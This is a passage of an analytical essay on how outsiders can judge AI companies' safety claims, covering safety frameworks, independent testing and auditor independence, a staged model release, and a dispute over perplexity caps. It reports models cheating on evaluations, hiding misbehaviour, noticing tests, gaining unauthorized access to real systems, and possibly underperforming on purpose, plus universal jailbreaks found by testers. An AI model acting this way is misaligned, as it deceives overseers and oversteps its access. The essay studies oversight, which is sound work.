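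A safety framework is still useful evidence when the company can rewrite it, mostly for detecting insincere objections. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sincere company's objection agrees with its own framework 90% of the time, while an insincere company that cannot change a rule it wrote two years ago agrees 50% of the time. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favor of sincerity, which raises an observer's estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to 64%. Disagreement has a ratio of 0.2, which lowers the estimate from 50% to 17%. If the insincere company can rewrite the rule before objecting, it will also agree 90% of the time, and agreement will no longer be evidence of sincerity.

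If a company revises its safety framework during a dispute in a way that helps its case, observers should give the revision almost no weight and use the previous version. They can give more weight to a revision that hurts the company's case, such as tightening a threshold while a regulator is threatening to enforce it.

Revisions made before a dispute are harder to judge, because a company may see trouble coming long before outsiders do. Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, before any public dispute but only eight days before it had to meet the standard. It surely knew how close it was, so the change should be judged like one made during a dispute. The February 2026 revision came more than three months before the Fable 5 order, which Anthropic could hardly have foreseen, so there is no reason to think it rewrote the policy to win that argument. But Anthropic did expect more powerful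 models, and it said openly that it wanted to change the policy before reaching the higher levels. Observers can trust the new version as a description of what Anthropic intends, but not as a limit on what it will do when those models arrive.

The law could make frameworks harder to escape, but SB 53's largest fine for a first violation is trivial compared with the value of six weeks of a frontier company's time. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the law's requirement to publish a framework. Calvin complains that this document is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and doesn't bind Anthropic at all on models it uses internally. Amodei says the company needs the flexibility. When a company with two such documents says it has followed its own rules, observers should check which one it is quoting.

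Observers should also check which rule was in force before the dispute began. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy between the February revision and May 26, two weeks before it released Fable 5. It publishes the old versions and marks the changes in the recent ones, so anyone can look this up.

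## Third-party testing and who controls it

A safety framework records the standard a company has set for itself, but observers also need to know whether the product meets it. Third-party evaluation, meaning tests by someone on neither side of the dispute, can show this if the tester is really independent.

### What a test can settle

In 2026 the British testing body UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models that OpenAI released to the public that July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, while the older GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. If the two models were equally good at this task, chance would produce a gap this large in Sol's favor about one time in 29.

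Results like these show what a product can do and whether other products can do the same. Observers need both facts to judge how large a hazard is and how much of it a restriction would remove. But the results can't show how much risk is acceptable. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about the release if one wants only vetted customers to have a model with Sol's abilities and the other thinks defenders need it too badly to wait.

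A test result can depend on the tester's scoring choices. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need (METR, 2026). Sol often cheated, so the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

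### Five conditions for independence

How far observers can trust a tester depends on at least five things:

- Who chooses the tester. A company can pick one that has been lenient before and drop one that hasn't.
- Who pays, whether in money or in free use of the product.
- What access the tester gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers unprotected versions of its models and live scores from its classifiers. They found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards.
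- How long the testing lasts. Failing to find a flaw in two days is weaker evidence than failing to find one in two months.
- Who may publish. If the company can block bad results, the good ones are worth less.

A tester can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Drug trials have the same problem, since a company that pays for a trial can also choose the comparison drug. The best evidence on how testers are chosen and paid comes from a trial of pollution auditors in India.

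### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution on three visits a year. The state could ban auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

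Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
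3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At the other plants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often putting them just below it. The reform cut that rate by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. If 40 of every 100 readings really exceed the limit and auditors never invent a violation, auditors under the old system would report 89 readings as within the limit, and about a third of those reports would be false. Under the reform, they would report 66 as within the limit, and one in 11 of those reports would be false.

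The plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the state punished extreme violations most harshly.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more truthfully at plants where someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work. The terms on which a tester works may therefore be better evidence of whether it reports truthfully than its good reputation is.

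The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, repeat readings do little good if plants can still reward lenient auditors with more business.

AI tests are also harder to repeat than pollution readings, as METR's three estimates show, so two honest testers could disagree. A plant that knows the date of an audit can run its filters that day, but an AI model may realize during a test that it is being tested. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Sol mentioned being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo could not tell whether Sol noticed less often or just mentioned it less often.

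### Who tests AI models, and on what terms

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test leading models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI had run about 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers also invite private specialists and nonprofits such as METR to test their models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had four private organizations spend more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, and says that before the launch it dealt with everything they found.

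METR got an unusually close look inside OpenAI after the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation as well as its findings. The table compares those terms with those for the two Gujarat systems and for UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6's safeguards.

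| Condition | Old Gujarat system | Gujarat reform | METR on Hugging Face | UK AISI on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tester? | The plant | Researchers, at random | OpenAI | OpenAI, through a continuing partnership |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central fund | No fee, but OpenAI gave about $400,000 of free model use | The UK government |
| What access? | Scheduled visits | Scheduled visits, with surprise checks afterward | About 1,300 records of agents' work and over 70,000 of their messages and files | The safety rules, the monitoring model's reasoning and live classifier labels |
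| How long? | About three days a year | About three days a year | Six days on site | Several rounds |
| Who controlled the report? | The auditor, who sent it to the plant and the state | The auditor, who sent it to the plant and the state | METR, but OpenAI could remove non-public information | OpenAI summarized the results in its system card |

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was an agent's name.

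OpenAI set the scope of METR's report, which left out earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The report therefore couldn't show whether OpenAI had responded properly to earlier warnings or whether the repairs would work.

Wijk and colleagues also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR's openness about this is a point in its favor. It doesn't need OpenAI's fees, but it does need OpenAI to let it in again, so it faces a milder version of the Gujarat auditors' problem.

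METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol came with similar conditions. OpenAI reviewed and approved the published version, and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI's summary in the system card links to METR's report but omits this warning and METR's observation that the model concealed misbehavior. Observers should therefore read the tester's own account where there is one.

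A second tester can provide a rough check. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of UK AISI's hacking tests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 15%. The tasks were different, so these results don't contradict each other. Together they are good evidence that Sol often cheats, but not that it cheats more than its predecessor.

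### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a system in which companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before wider release, according to Fortune (2026). Officials hadn't worked out the details when the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

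OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, two weeks after the order against Fable 5, it gave about 20 government-approved companies access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The same day, OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. OpenAI objected to the procedure and its effect on users, but did not say that the hazard was negligible. It even gave uncertainty about what Sol could do as one reason for a phased release. This concession makes its account somewhat more believable, since a company that only wanted to sell the model sooner had little reason to include it.

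OpenAI also made the checkable claim that Sol was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at "reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks". The system card limits the claim about attacks to "hardened targets". That limit matters because Sol completed the whole attack in most attempts on UK AISI's simulated network, which had no active defenders.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public launch followed on July 9.

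The official was describing the law, and the source was probably describing what everyone involved understood. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could reasonably expect an order if it refused the request, so its cooperation doesn't show that it thought the extra testing was necessary.

### Did the government treat the two companies equally?

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found worked on 10% of test tasks at first and on none after repairs, but that result covered only one attack and showed little about others. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of its tests, often within hours, and some let the model complete long tasks. OpenAI worked to block the ones UK AISI reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

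UK AISI had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the time of its release. The government still forced it off the market over a narrower flaw, but raised no public objection when GPT-5.6 went on general sale. This looks like favoritism toward OpenAI, though there may be other explanations.

The tests may not have been equally hard on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, it could see the monitoring model's reasoning and how the classifiers labeled each attempt, which real attackers can't. Observers can't use the results to rank the safeguards unless UK AISI had the same help and the same time with Fable 5.

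The government may also have thought GPT-5.6 the less dangerous model if someone got past its safeguards. Officials had said they were worried about models at or above the level of Anthropic's Mythos, and Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT-5.6*, judged Sol to be "still short of Mythos". But OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, on one exploit-writing test. UK AISI also reached much the same conclusion about Sol and Mythos 5, finding that each could attack at least small, poorly defended networks from the inside. That finding sets only a minimum, so their capabilities could still differ widely. On this evidence Sol was probably less dangerous, but not clearly by enough to justify such different treatment.

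Timing may matter more. Anyone could use Fable 5 when Amazon reported its jailbreak, whereas only about 20 approved companies had GPT-5.6 while CAISI was testing it, so officials could wait for the results. OpenAI had also been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 order, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had notified the government in advance too, so this doesn't distinguish the companies much.

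UK AISI's findings show that the US government wasn't enforcing a rule against universal jailbreaks on every company. They can't show whether the government was applying a sensible rule about dangerous abilities, had learned from the Fable 5 episode, or preferred OpenAI. It is also not public whether American officials had seen the findings before the launch. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that the administration was "deciding company by company". Trahan is a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, but she was right that there was no settled process.

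Observers could judge much better whether companies were treated equally if one body tested both models with the same access and for the same length of time, and the government published its threshold in advance. But the executive order calls for a classified process to assess models' hacking abilities, so a company that officials treated more harshly than its rival might be unable to prove it.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

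In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no details and did not link the firings to METR.

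The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had let her do this for recruiting and that she had asked the IT staff to end her access. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In their joint letter, the researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

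Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could have shared something OpenAI's rules prohibited. A company that disliked what METR was learning could also have enforced a vague rule strictly. OpenAI has ordinary legal reasons not to discuss former employees, so its silence about details is only weak evidence against it. The researchers have their reputations to protect, but Korbak's account is specific enough for a neutral investigator to check, because METR should know what he sent.

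The researchers fear that OpenAI will use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or limiting outside auditors' access. Outsiders can check for this by comparing METR's terms in the next investigation with those it had in August. Even if the firings were justified, they could make testing harder. METR depended on OpenAI's staff to answer questions and collect data, and employees who have seen a colleague escorted out of the building may volunteer less information.

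UK AISI is less exposed to this kind of pressure because it doesn't depend on OpenAI for its existence and can publish some findings itself. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar of Texas noted in a letter that the institute disclosed on August 4 that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during its tests, which involved real accounts and services outside the test.

### Anthropic's review and the White House auditors

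On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It later said it was planning an independent review with METR. Anthropic chose the reviewer itself, as OpenAI had, so the review's value will depend heavily on its scope. METR says a full investigation should examine whether particular training caused the misbehavior and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to the AI news site The Decoder. OpenAI kept its earlier training incidents and planned fixes out of METR's Hugging Face investigation. If Anthropic lets METR examine its own training incidents and planned fixes, that will be better evidence of openness than the decision to hold a review.

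Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

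If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, with CAISI repeating a random fifth of the tests. If an auditor falsified the results of ten tests, there would be about an 89% chance that CAISI would repeat at least one of them.

The companies could reasonably object that few auditors have the necessary skills, and that an auditor assigned to OpenAI this year might go to Google next year knowing OpenAI's secrets. Gujarat addressed the skills problem by certifying auditors before they could take part. Secrecy is a harder problem for AI companies, and restrictions on what auditors may publish would protect embarrassing results as well as trade secrets. If reports stated at the top whether the company had removed anything important, as METR's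 do, readers would at least know when to be suspicious.

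## The dispute over perplexity as a limit on AI capability

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about what outside auditors should measure. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart their systems get, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested measuring this with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

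OpenAI's chief scientist had made the technical case eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which companies would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures, offering to collaborate and listing three drawbacks.

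### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

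A lower loss indicates a more capable model, so a cap on capability would be a minimum loss. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began producing important mathematical results, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

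These figures describe a model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a company rewards it for good answers.

### Why the companies' numbers don't compare

Companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose a text is 16 bytes long. One model splits it into four tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while another splits it into eight and has a perplexity of 2. The second looks twice as good, but both gave the whole text the same probability, 1 in 256. Bits per byte removes the difference:

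bits per byte = tokens × log₂(perplexity) / bytes

The first model scores 4 × 2 / 16 and the second 8 × 1 / 16, which are both 0.5.

OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) mentions a worry that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If the newer method needs 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure), a model as good as GPT-4 would show a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91, so an uncorrected chart would understate progress at that step.

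Perplexity scores in a common unit still aren't comparable if companies test on different texts, because some code is more predictable than other code. OpenAI has used its own unpublished code as the test since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and Anthropic uses its own too. Pachocki had listed the difficulty of comparing companies among four problems with his proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think this one is easy to fix. They say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a third party could build one test set for everyone.

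### What perplexity misses

Kaplan first objects that loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
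| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 16.6 points a year, if Anthropic's version of the index has the same scale as the public one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

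OpenAI's own account supports Kaplan on this point. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and reported that letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its perplexity. Such reasoning is much of what separates o1 and o3 from GPT-4o.

The objection would fail if newer models scored no higher than older ones with the same loss. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's capability score from its release date and its loss before reinforcement learning, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3. The first figure would be about zero if Kaplan were wrong, and about equal to the second if loss didn't matter. It was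 52% of the second, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

So perplexity misses roughly half of the progress, at least in these models. Ivanov infers that a cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress, in which case a year of improvement would take about 23 months. He doubts that the result applies directly to the leading companies, which would put more effort into reinforcement learning under a cap. But a cap might slow progress more than he estimates, because open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models. Some of their gains at a fixed loss may therefore come from other companies' better pretraining, which a universal cap would also slow.

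Kaplan's examples are also somewhat old. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress had to come from other sources. OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell quickly in 2026. A cap set now would block pretraining gains that were mostly absent when OpenAI built o1 and o3.

### Gaming the number

A perplexity limit would give a company a reason to make its model look worse than it is. Kaplan argues that the company could do this while sacrificing almost nothing, by adjusting its training so that the loss rises but the model is no weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of his post.

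Larsen and colleagues and Ivanov give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. A subtler version would be enough to evade a limit on perplexity. Suppose one token in every thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of those a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁶. This alone raises its average loss from 0.70, in the range where OpenAI expects transformative abilities, to 0.76, a level OpenAI has already reached.

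An auditor would catch this trick by looking at the tokens the model predicts worst. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They are less sure about changes that have legitimate uses, such as a new way of splitting text into tokens or training a model to predict several tokens at once.

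Nobody seems to have shown that a company could fool competent auditors. To test this directly, one team could raise a model's loss as far as possible without making the model less capable, and a second team with full access could try to find out what the first team did. If the second team usually succeeded with reasonable effort, this objection would be much weaker.

Kaplan would also measure capability after all training is finished, but such measures have their own problems. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR scored cheating. In November, METR staff warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A model might also do badly on a capability test on purpose. Perplexity could therefore be harder to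 cheat on than the alternatives, even if it is a poor measure. Larsen and colleagues make a similar point about the written safety cases that companies might offer instead.

### More reinforcement learning

If companies can't improve pretraining, Kaplan expects them to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The model learns to do whatever earns the reward, which can mean cheating if the task is flawed. Anthropic has thousands of these training tasks, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. It is to Anthropic's credit that he says so, and the claim is more believable because it reflects badly on the company's own work.

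Companies would very likely shift their efforts toward reinforcement learning under a perplexity cap, since they have made that shift before. The best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the change roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. But that shift happened without a cap. Companies already have reason to do as much reinforcement learning as is worthwhile, so the important question is how much more they would do under a cap.

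There is less evidence that a model with a smaller pretraining stage and more reinforcement learning would be more dangerous than an equally capable model with more pretraining and less reinforcement learning. Flawed training tasks can cause incidents, but those incidents don't show that the balance between the two stages makes a model more dangerous. Researchers could test this by training one model of each kind and comparing how often they cheat or evade monitoring. If there were no difference, Kaplan's third objection would mostly fail.

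Larsen and colleagues accept that companies might reach very powerful systems through reinforcement learning alone. They still favor the proposal because other limits could be added later. They consider perplexity an incomplete basis for a limit, but one that would be harmful only if adopting it led people to neglect better measures.

### Objecting to a measure or to any limit

Someone who says a speed camera is inaccurate may want a better camera or no speed limit. One way to tell is to ask whether the objection would apply equally to any limit.

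The objection about GPT-4.5 and o3 applies to a limit on pretraining loss and disappears if the limit also covers what the finished model can do. Another common objection applies much more widely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that companies held back by a cap could use the time to find better ways to train models, so progress could jump if someone lifted or broke the cap. Larsen and colleagues share this concern but point out that almost every way of slowing AI has the same problem, including delays before a company uses a new model. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period is a delay of that kind, so Anthropic can't consistently treat the risk of a jump as a decisive reason to reject a limit.

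Kaplan wants companies to track loss alongside the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies and check the numbers. This dispute is about how to build a limit. In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, by contrast, OpenAI named no technical requirement that it would accept from a state.

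The two sides are also closer than headlines about the dispute suggest. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan described the proposal accurately. Both proposals still share many of the gaps in DuPont's promise. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not name a judge, and "a certain concrete milestone" could mean almost anything until someone defines it.

### Who would gain from a perplexity limit?

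Outsiders can only infer the companies' interests here. A cap on pretraining would hurt whichever company is ahead in pretraining, because rivals could catch up. Outsiders can't tell which company that is, since the losses aren't comparable. A cap would help whichever company gets more from reinforcement learning. On Kaplan's figures, OpenAI gained 22 points at a nearly constant loss and Anthropic gained 10. That might give OpenAI a reason to favor a cap, but it is at most a hint, because the models are too old and their starting points too different.

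Anthropic had a clearer interest in the timing. It had just postponed its next pretraining run until January, so a cap would affect it little before then but might restrict it a great deal afterward. Its unreleased November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and scored well above Fable 5.2, its best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. A strict limit on loss could therefore hurt Anthropic. But Kaplan also wants to include capability scores, and a strict limit on those could hurt Anthropic too, which suggests he isn't looking for an easy way out.

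A limit on computing power would probably have suited Anthropic better. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Both of California's bills use that threshold, so a limit set there would not have applied to most of that year's models.

### What publishing the figures adds

Observers can check Kaplan's argument about GPT-4.5 and o3 without trusting Anthropic or considering its motives. The loss figures are OpenAI's, and OpenAI would have every reason to object if he had misquoted them. The capability scores come from an internal version of the index, which Anthropic distinguishes from the public leaderboard, but all the models were public, so other people can test them.

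Publishing the loss curves also had a downside for both companies. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI went first, without knowing whether anyone would follow, so its disclosure is the stronger signal. By the time Anthropic published, Mowshowitz had called on it to do so, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" Both companies may also have benefited, because a curve showing a big improvement in an unreleased model is good news for investors, and Anthropic's shares had been trading for about two weeks.

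Kaplan's offer to collaborate has so far committed Anthropic to nothing. It would carry more weight if Anthropic ran its models on a test set it didn't choose and let someone else publish the results.

Outsiders have not been able to check the loss figures because they have neither the test code nor the models as they were before reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of the company's measurement method, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Ord has also pointed out that newer models train on more code, which could exaggerate their progress on a test made of code. Ivanov found that open-weight models gave much the same result on ordinary web text as on code, which makes this second worry less serious. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at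 a real competitive cost", but The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier.

Anthropic's preferred measures may be even harder for the public to check. In October METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the things Kaplan wants companies to track. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions mattered. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If Anthropic can still redact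 what they find, the public will have to take the evaluators' word for much of it.

A perplexity test would be easier to make public. An outside body could write code and text that no model has seen, run both companies' pretrained models on it, and publish the results in bits per byte without revealing how either company trained its models.
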